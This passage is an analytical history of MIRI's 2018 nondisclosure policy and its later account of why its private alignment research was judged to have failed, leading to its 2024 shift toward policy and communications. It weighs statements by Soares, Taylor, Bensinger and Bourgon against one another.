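MIRI planned to use its recruitment programmes to offset some of the first drawback. Soares was not very worried about the second, because he thought outsiders were getting little from the work anyway. He did regret losing collaborations with the few who shared MIRI's interests. He expected MIRI to bear the full effect of most of the other drawbacks.

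He wrote that these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier for most of its research. By 2018 MIRI was less concerned with outreach and less constrained by money. In its review of 2017, MIRI called that year its best so far for fundraising, thanks to Open Philanthropy and donors from the cryptocurrency community. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) records a grant of $3.75 million over three years, after a $500,000 grant in 2016. By late November 2018, MIRI had raised about $4.3 million that year and had reserves for about a year and a half.

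MIRI could afford to publish less partly because its published work had helped to bring in this money. A donor who reviewed AI safety organisations at the end of 2017 attributed the larger grant mainly to one expert's admiration for MIRI's published result on logical induction. People who now argue about the policy seldom mention money, although Soares gave it as a reason for the timing.

### How others understood the policy

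Within a week, accounts of MIRI's reasons began to narrow. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that MIRI feared open publishing could aid progress towards an uncontrolled superintelligence. It called the policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to the question of how openly to discuss dangerous work. That fear was one of Soares's reasons, but the article gave no indication that MIRI also considered its ideas too unfinished to be worth explaining.

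In the LessWrong comments on Bensinger's announcement of the post, Ben Pace found the case for focus persuasive, but thought secrecy was a very bad strategy for outreach and for building a field. Another commenter said that biosecurity researchers faced a similar problem, because discussing how to prevent an attack might give somebody the idea for one. He agreed that keeping what one thinks separate from what one says had a real drawback.

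Others worried about people who did not work at MIRI yet. Donald Hobson pointed out that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were probably still students, who needed MIRI's current work to find out whether they were suited to the field. He suggested posting rough notes once MIRI was confident that they were safe. A doctoral student planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited effects feared spending years on something MIRI had already worked out. Another commenter thought such duplication might be useful, since independent teams are less likely to overlook the same fatal flaw. The teams would eventually have to compare their results to get that benefit.

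Jessica Taylor gives the most detailed recollections in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021; CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality). She left MIRI in 2017, before the formal policy began. She wrote that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner, which is consistent with the strategy update of April 2017. She also recalled that many colleagues had secret projects she learned almost nothing about.

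According to Taylor, she and other researchers were told not even to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. She also recalled that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post on when AGI might arrive, saying that a serious conversation about the question would bring AGI closer. Some told her she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract.

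If Taylor remembers the rule correctly, MIRI's practice in 2017 differed sharply from what Soares described a year later. He wanted researchers to share ideas freely inside MIRI and worry about danger afterwards, while she remembered restrictions on what colleagues could tell each other. MIRI may have meant the later policy to correct this, or it may have kept some of the restrictions. Yudkowsky's standard of giving information only to those who need it makes her recollection more plausible, but he was describing an ideal AGI project, not MIRI itself.

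Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that he felt misunderstood in a few places. He did not go through the old conversations one by one, and he neither confirmed nor denied the rule about asking colleagues. His main example was about a plan to use a limited AGI to make the future safe. He wrote that Taylor had perhaps heard "we" as MIRI when he meant humanity. Taylor answered that she had not meant to imply that the group in the plan had to be MIRI.

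Most of the argument that followed was about the cause of a severe mental health crisis that Taylor described having in October 2017, which she connected partly with the atmosphere around MIRI. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought that a different social circle was mainly responsible. Taylor responded in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), where she noted that her first post had fallen from more than 200 points to 61 on LessWrong's voting system while Alexander's comment had risen to 382. The dispute may have led readers to trust her less on every subject, but it is not evidence about MIRI's rules on secrecy.

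Elsewhere on LessWrong, people defended secrecy in general terms. One argued that an organisation has to set its secrecy rules before it knows that it has a dangerous secret, because afterwards may be too late. This is a good reason to have a procedure ready, but it doesn't show that the procedure should cover most results.

### Secrecy and the suspicion of a private project

Some critics connect the policy with a plan to build an AI. In the thread under Dai's 2025 post, one commenter called the MIRI of those years uncooperative, saying that its research was closed, that it trusted nobody else to build a superintelligence, and that it hoped for a pivotal act. Habryka guessed, more mildly, that MIRI may have been trying to build an aligned AI. Taylor's account offers some support, since she remembered the task as developing a theory that would "help us develop Friendly AI faster" than the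 rest of the world could develop AGI. The word "us" is ambiguous here in the same way that Soares complained about.

Soares did not give such a project as a reason for secrecy in 2018. He wrote that MIRI's findings would eventually have to reach the world if they were to influence how humanity builds AI. He also imagined handing unfinished ideas to a project that cared about the common good, had a strong security culture and wanted MIRI's kind of research. Both statements suggest he expected other people to use the results, though MIRI could have planned for that and still kept the option of building something itself. Others gave the private project as a reason later, and no text from the time confirms it.

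The fear of dangerous ideas, by contrast, goes back to at least 2013. MIRI first treated it as a limit on what to study, then as one of two reasons to withhold a new programme, and in 2018 as one of five reasons for a general policy. Many later accounts give only this reason. In MIRI's 2024 summary of its history, Bourgon called the research of 2017 to 2020 "engineering-heavy" but did not mention that MIRI had kept most of it private.

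### Which costs can be shown

| Expected cost | Evidence | Did it occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | MIRI had hired two of the ten research staff it wanted by November 2018, but this was too early for the announcement to have had an effect | Unknown |
| Slower progress elsewhere | Outsiders feared duplicating MIRI's work, but cannot compare theirs with results they have not seen | Unknown |
| Less criticism | Taylor knew almost nothing about colleagues' secret projects in 2017 | Probably |
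| Funding | MIRI ran no formal fundraiser in the winter of 2020 or the four years after it | No sign of a shortage |
| Social and administrative costs | Taylor described rules against asking questions and pressure not to write about AGI timelines | Yes, by her account |

Donors had trouble judging MIRI's research even before the policy. Open Philanthropy said so when explaining its small 2016 grant. The donor who reviewed the field in 2017 warned that MIRI might produce valuable work that outsiders could not assess, because so much of its work already appeared as forum posts instead of papers. The policy made MIRI's research harder to judge, but MIRI's finances suggest that its main supporters were willing to rely on trust.

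Later testimony suggests that the harm to researchers lasted. Thomas Kwa talked about his work with a MIRI team from September 2022 to September 2023 in *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*. In the discussion of confidentiality, one participant had wanted a project to become less private once the team had real research directions and needed feedback on them. Another had heard a few people say that MIRI's confidentiality norms had harmed them. These remarks concern later work, and the second is weak evidence because it is hearsay about unnamed people, but they describe the loss of criticism that Soares had predicted.

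*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* makes a different criticism. It supports the idea of a central organisation where the best researchers share everything with one another and nothing with outsiders, which would allow both collaboration and secrecy. But it argues that MIRI had not lived up to this role, and should have housed many more small teams trying different approaches. Secrecy does less harm in a large organisation, because researchers can find critics among their colleagues. MIRI was small and, if Taylor is right, had also made some of those colleagues unavailable as critics.

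### What outsiders can check, and what MIRI has released

Soares expected the policy to bring a significant net increase in the speed of research. Outsiders cannot test this, because they would need to see the results and have some idea of what MIRI would have achieved if it had kept publishing. They also cannot tell whether any withheld result was dangerous, and MIRI could not prove that a result was dangerous without revealing it. Neither Taylor nor Habryka can describe the confidential years from close up. Readers also could not check Soares's judgment in 2020 that the research had largely failed.

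MIRI has since released some older material, including Yudkowsky's document on AGI projects. The staff member who published it in 2022 said it had been on some colleagues' to-do list for years, but nobody had produced a revision that MIRI was happy with. By then, MIRI was less sure how best to make the future go well, and had come to think that success was more likely if more people discussed the problem candidly. Yudkowsky and Soares also had more time to share their thinking, because they were no longer focused on alignment research.

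Lack of time was one of the reasons for secrecy in 2018, so this change of practice fits the original mix of reasons and would be hard to explain if danger had been the only one. But the document covers strategy, and most of the technical work from 2017 to 2020 remains unpublished, so another group could spend years on an approach that MIRI had already tried and abandoned.

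## How MIRI explained the end of its research strategy

Because MIRI kept most of its later research private, outsiders had to rely on MIRI's own reports of its progress. At first these included numerical predictions, which MIRI scored a year later. MIRI stopped making these predictions in 2019, and in December 2020 Soares announced that the research he had been most excited about had largely failed. MIRI has since explained the change several times, and has not always given the same cause.

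### The yearly predictions

Soares predicted progress each year on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable) until 2018, when Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, took over. According to MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), the scores left out research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon.

Garrabrant also regrouped the research areas. "Embedded world-models" covers how an agent can model a world it is part of, and includes logical uncertainty. "Robust delegation" covers how people can trust a highly capable agent to carry out a task for them. "Subsystem alignment" covers how to keep the parts of an AI from working at cross purposes.

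| Area | 2015: predicted, achieved | 2016: predicted, achieved | 2017: predicted, achieved | 2018: predicted, achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded world-models | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Robust delegation | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | – | – | – | 2, 2 |
| Other | – | – | – | 2, 2 |

MIRI's best scores came from its work on logical uncertainty. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) explains that its researchers had split the subject into two problems. The first was how to make a reasoner's probabilities respect known logical relations, so that the probabilities of two claims that exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The second was how to make them reflect observed patterns, so that a reasoner who has seen enough digits of π expects 8s and 3s equally often. MIRI had an algorithm for each problem, but the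 two algorithms seemed incompatible. In 2016, Garrabrant solved both problems at once with logical induction. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), logical induction also helped with several problems about trusting successors, a subject MIRI had planned to neglect that year because it thought it lacked the tools.

Open Philanthropy was less impressed than Soares, and concluded from the review behind its 2016 grant that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on agent foundations. The two judgements do not strictly contradict each other, because Soares was comparing MIRI's results with his own expectations, as MIRI made clear in its 2016 strategy update.

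MIRI pointed out that the new grouping makes its predictions look better than they were. In 2016, progress on Vingean reflection exceeded Soares's prediction, while progress on error tolerance and value specification fell short of his predictions. All three topics now fall mostly under robust delegation, where the prediction of 3 looks nearly right because the score was 4. MIRI's review of 2017 also lists the 2016 prediction for embedded world-models as 3. Two other MIRI posts list it as 5, so the 3 was probably a copying error, but it makes MIRI appear to have beaten its forecast.

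For 2018, Garrabrant's predictions were too high in three areas and right in two, and each of the older areas had its lowest score so far. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) says that more of the year's research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected, and that the scores were not meant as a guide to MIRI's overall progress. MIRI made no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell how much it would disclose. This was a fair reason to stop predicting public results, but MIRI could have kept scoring its private research without describing it. By stopping altogether, it gave up its only regular numerical check on its own optimism.

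### Confidence in the private research

The scores did not cover the software-based programme that MIRI began in 2017, so its leaders' descriptions are the only public record of how that work went. In November 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". MIRI had not known whether Fallenstein's intuitions would prove right when she began the programme's predecessor, but he wrote that the research had since kept opening new lines of inquiry. Some of his colleagues hoped it would eventually help with every basic problem in aligning an AGI that carries out limited tasks.

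In May 2019 MIRI said that progress on the new directions was "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations, but that the work was going significantly slower than it would like, partly because of the usual difficulties of software development.

In MIRI's December 2019 fundraiser post, Soares reported that progress that year had been slower than expected but steady, and that he felt less confused each week than the week before. He gave the example of noticing that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and similar relations, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He had expected more exciting results by then and was disappointed by how much time had gone into clearing up his own thinking. But he still thought MIRI was on a productive track, and he expected exciting results on central alignment problems "reasonably soon".

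Soares may have been becoming less confused, as he said, or he may only have been getting used to MIRI's framework. MIRI published nothing that would let outsiders tell which. His admission that the results were disappointing is better evidence than his optimism, because MIRI was asking donors for $1 million in the same post.

Lack of money or staff does not seem to have been the main obstacle. By December 2019 MIRI had added eight of the ten research staff it wanted, with a ninth due in February, and it planned to hire about ten more by the end of 2021. Its spending rose from about $2.1 million in 2017 to more than $7.4 million in 2020. MIRI had expected more engineers to speed up the research, though some of the new staff had little time to show what they could do before MIRI changed strategy.

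### What Soares meant by "largely failed"

In MIRI's December 2020 year-end update, Soares wrote that the search for an alternative to gradient descent, the private research that had excited him most, had largely failed "in the sense that neither Eliezer nor I have sufficient hope in it" to keep devoting their main efforts to it. This claim was narrower than his best-known phrase suggests, since it covered only that research and concerned where the two of them would spend their time. Soares did not say that anyone had shown the approach to be impossible, and he and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the underlying theory. Some staff stayed to try to rescue the work, while others moved to different experiments or left MIRI.

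He named three possible causes of the failure and did not choose between them. MIRI might have carried out the project badly, the subject might be inherently difficult, or the theory might be flawed. Another team could succeed with the same ideas if MIRI had carried out the project badly, but if the theory was flawed, a better team would only find that out sooner.

Soares explained more clearly why he and Yudkowsky had lost hope. Part of the reason was that the work was going too slowly, given when they expected AGI and how hard they thought alignment was. A project that needs another twenty years is reasonable if AGI is forty years away but hopeless if it is ten years away, so "failed" meant in part that MIRI did not expect to finish in time.

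The pandemic may have affected when MIRI reached this conclusion. In March 2020 much of its staff moved to more rural areas, where some researchers lived and worked together. MIRI said this had led to faster feedback, more experiments on the most important questions, and more changes of direction, the biggest being the move away from the 2017 programme.

In December 2020 MIRI's leaders wanted a better plan for alignment, and did not propose to turn from research to policy. They remained pessimistic about most of the plans other groups had put forward. They were considering whether to host several approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry over some ideas from the old programme.

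Some readers took the update to mean that MIRI was giving up on agent foundations. In an online discussion, a MIRI employee replied that MIRI was scaling back the new research directions and was still working on problems linked to agent foundations. The person who started the discussion had used "agent foundations" for any attempt to understand agency at a basic level, which would include the private programme, while the employee meant MIRI's 2014 agenda and the work that grew out of it. The rest of the update supports the employee, since MIRI named two new theoretical frameworks as its most interesting public work of the year. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents that does not assume a fixed boundary between agent and environment. The other was infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true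 one.

In 2020, MIRI therefore gave up on the programme it had praised without publishing scores for it, and kept agent foundations, whose scores had fallen in 2018. The decision is less strange given that the scores also left out private work on agent foundations. But nobody could have predicted it from the numbers MIRI published.

### The search for another plan

According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI's yearly spending fell from a peak of $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, to $5.4 million in 2022. Bourgon later wrote that in 2021 and 2022 MIRI had looked for more promising plans, supported both agent foundations and the 2017 programme on a smaller scale, and talked with others working on AI risk. The employee's correction is therefore accurate for December 2020, but it does not show that MIRI kept up the same level of support afterwards.

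MIRI's leaders also wrote pessimistic essays and dialogues in these years. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. Bourgon, summarizing the main points, wrote that MIRI expected people to build AI smarter than themselves soon. He said MIRI was pessimistic mainly because humanity's understanding of how to align such systems seemed vastly worse than it would probably need to be. In these texts, the difficulty of alignment was the main cause of the pessimism, and short timelines made the problem urgent.

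The 2022 essay usually known as "Death with Dignity" is poor evidence of what MIRI had decided. Yudkowsky presented it as a new MIRI strategy, but a critic later called it a fake strategy update, and a commenter who considered MIRI honest still found the essay needlessly confusing.

Rob Bensinger gave a plainer explanation in 2022, when someone asked online what MIRI's plan was. He said MIRI had no organisational plan for solving alignment. If an idea offered even a "tiny scrap of hope" and lacked money, MIRI would make sure it got funding, whether at MIRI or elsewhere. If an idea offered significant hope, he expected MIRI to put everything it had into it, as it had with the new directions from 2017. MIRI had concluded in late 2020 that these were moving too slowly to offer significant hope, though they might still offer a scrap. In 2022, Bensinger knew of no idea that offered more than a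 scrap.

Like Soares, he gave slow progress as the cause, and he confirmed that MIRI had not declared the work worthless. He added that MIRI as a whole had diversified away from the agent foundations agenda years before, although Garrabrant, Demski and others continued to work on related problems. He said he was speaking for himself, though colleagues had contributed to his answer.

### The mission update of January 2024

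Bourgon gave two reasons for putting policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public response to its warnings in 2023 had made it more hopeful about an international agreement. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to.

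AI had also advanced faster than some at MIRI expected. Bourgon wrote that OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of his colleagues think it more plausible that developers could reach a world-destroying AGI with few or no further breakthroughs in algorithms. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers estimated how many years away AGI was. The median was 9 years, and the mean was 14.6 years because one person had answered 52.

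Bourgon wrote that MIRI changed its research strategy because there had been little progress across the whole field, "including at MIRI", compared with what was needed. MIRI would continue some alignment research, but he doubted that it would produce results in time unless policy gave researchers longer to work.

Bourgon mentioned in a footnote that Soares and Yudkowsky had a more radical view. They thought people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to pursue ways to enhance human intelligence, such as copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. This comes close to the alternative Dai had favoured for years. On this view, the difficulty of alignment was in itself a reason to end the research, since a few more decades of work by people like MIRI's staff would not be enough.

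In its update at the end of 2024, MIRI repeated its judgement that research, both at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It said that it had started its cutbacks in late 2020 and 2021, and had turned to communications and governance research in 2023.

### What happened to the agent foundations team

MIRI published no newsletters between July 2022 and April 2024. When they resumed, MIRI said that it was still supporting technical research programmes. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue their research independently.

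According to the newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky had originally set up and "sponsored" the team. The main reason MIRI gave for the separation was that AI had since advanced quickly and the two had become more pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group whose money MIRI would administer, before deciding on a complete separation. In the same newsletter, MIRI expressed alarm that OpenAI had disbanded its long-term alignment team, but did not connect this with its own decision.

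The researchers do not seem to have wanted to leave. MIRI called the change a parting of ways, but Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. In August 2024 he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not found funding. He said the process leading to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

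In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), one reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development would drop this work. The reader argued that a pause is useful because it gives people time to do something, so MIRI might at least have managed the funding for research on problems it thought somebody had to solve. This is a good objection to an explanation based only on timelines, because if MIRI's new policy succeeded, researchers would have far more time, and long-term theory would be one of the best ways to use it.

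A member of MIRI's staff, apparently Bensinger, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. He said its leaders did not have "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it, though he personally thought it was good that the work existed. So MIRI's leaders also had more doubts about this programme than about other research, which is not clear from the newsletter.

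Another commenter at first thought the decision was a serious mistake and drafted an open letter against it. After talking to the team, he concluded that its members would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could raise money and set their own agendas. A new group, AFFINE, sought funding for several of them but received relatively little, and the researchers still expected to need to apply separately.

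MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" in the newsletter and has not described that work as a failure. An employee, giving a personal opinion in a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" because it had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

### MIRI's accounts of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 MIRI began its first fundraiser in six years, to pay for its campaign against building superintelligence. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* says that MIRI's main focus "from 2000 to ~2022" was technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. This conflicts with the record. MIRI first set out to build such an AI as fast as possible, without research on its safety, and by Bourgon's own account it mainly built communities from about 2006 to 2012. The December 2024 update is more careful,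 saying only that MIRI focused on technical problems for most of its history.

MIRI's 2025 account gives much more prominence to the behaviour of AI companies than the earlier accounts do. MIRI wrote that the leading companies were "explicitly rushing to create superintelligence" and that the world needed to stop the race. In January 2024 Bourgon had called it a hopeful sign that the heads of three of these companies had signed a public statement treating extinction from AI as a global priority. In 2025 MIRI gave the race as the reason for its campaign, but not as the reason its research had ended. If the race were used to explain the 2020 decision, it would be a reason added later, since Soares did not mention companies at all.

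MIRI also quoted the warning from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone. In that warning, the danger comes from how little people understand about alignment, so technical difficulty remained part of MIRI's argument. MIRI said it still supported a small amount of in-house alignment research.

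*Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (June 2026) says that MIRI's strategy and the world had changed significantly since 2019, but gives no further reason for the change in strategy. The fundraiser brought in about $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds, against a target of $6 million. Afterwards MIRI received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. In 2024 MIRI had not known whether people who had paid for alignment research would also pay for communications and policy. Returning donors gave 62% of the money that came directly from individuals during the fundraiser, so many of them were evidently willing to do so.

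### Was technical difficulty the main reason?

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai wrote that new evidence about the technical difficulty of alignment was the main reason MIRI gave up its plan. MIRI's own explanations only partly support this.

| Date | Account | Main cause named | Other causes named |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Soares's statement | Lack of progress on MIRI's own programme | Timelines; the difficulty of alignment |
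| 2021–2022 | Essays and dialogues, as Bourgon summarised them | Difficulty of alignment compared with what people understood | Short timelines |
| 2022 | Bensinger's comments | Lack of progress on MIRI's own programme | None |
| January 2024 | Bourgon's mission update | Lack of progress across the field | Faster AI progress; a more receptive public and politicians |
| June 2024 | Newsletter on the agent foundations team | Short timelines | None; a staff comment adds low hope for this programme in particular |
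| December 2024 | Year-end update | Lack of progress at MIRI and elsewhere | None |
| December 2025 | Fundraiser post | Behaviour of AI companies, as the reason for the campaign | Inadequate techniques and understanding |
| June 2026 | Report on donations | None | None |

Dai was right that difficulty mattered throughout. Slow progress by capable, well-funded people is some evidence that a problem is hard, but it could also mean that they carried out a good idea badly, a possibility Soares expressly left open in 2020. Difficulty alone would not have forced MIRI to change course, since a hard problem is still worth working on if there is enough time. Dai's summary omits timelines, which Soares mentioned in 2020 and which MIRI gave as its main reason for parting with the agent foundations team. It also omits the public response in 2023, without which MIRI might have kept looking for a better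 research plan.

The summary also depends on which plan Dai meant. His post was about building a world-altering Friendly AI, and MIRI had moved away from that before its private research failed. In 2013 Yudkowsky was already setting aside the most ambitious version because it was too difficult, which supports Dai. By December 2017 MIRI's published plan allowed for almost anyone to build the first AGI. Soares reported the failure of the private research three years later, so that failure cannot explain the change.

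MIRI's main reason in both 2020 and January 2024 was that alignment research was going too slowly for the time available. Both times, it also thought that most other groups were working on the wrong things. But in 2020 Soares was explaining why he and Yudkowsky had stopped concentrating on one research programme, and he wanted to replace it with a better one. In 2024 Bourgon's claim was about the whole field, and MIRI responded by asking governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI.

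In the 2024 update, Bourgon quoted Soares's admission but left out the three possible causes that followed it. Anyone who wants to try the approach again would need to know whether the theory was wrong or MIRI carried it out badly, and MIRI did not return to that question in its later explanations.
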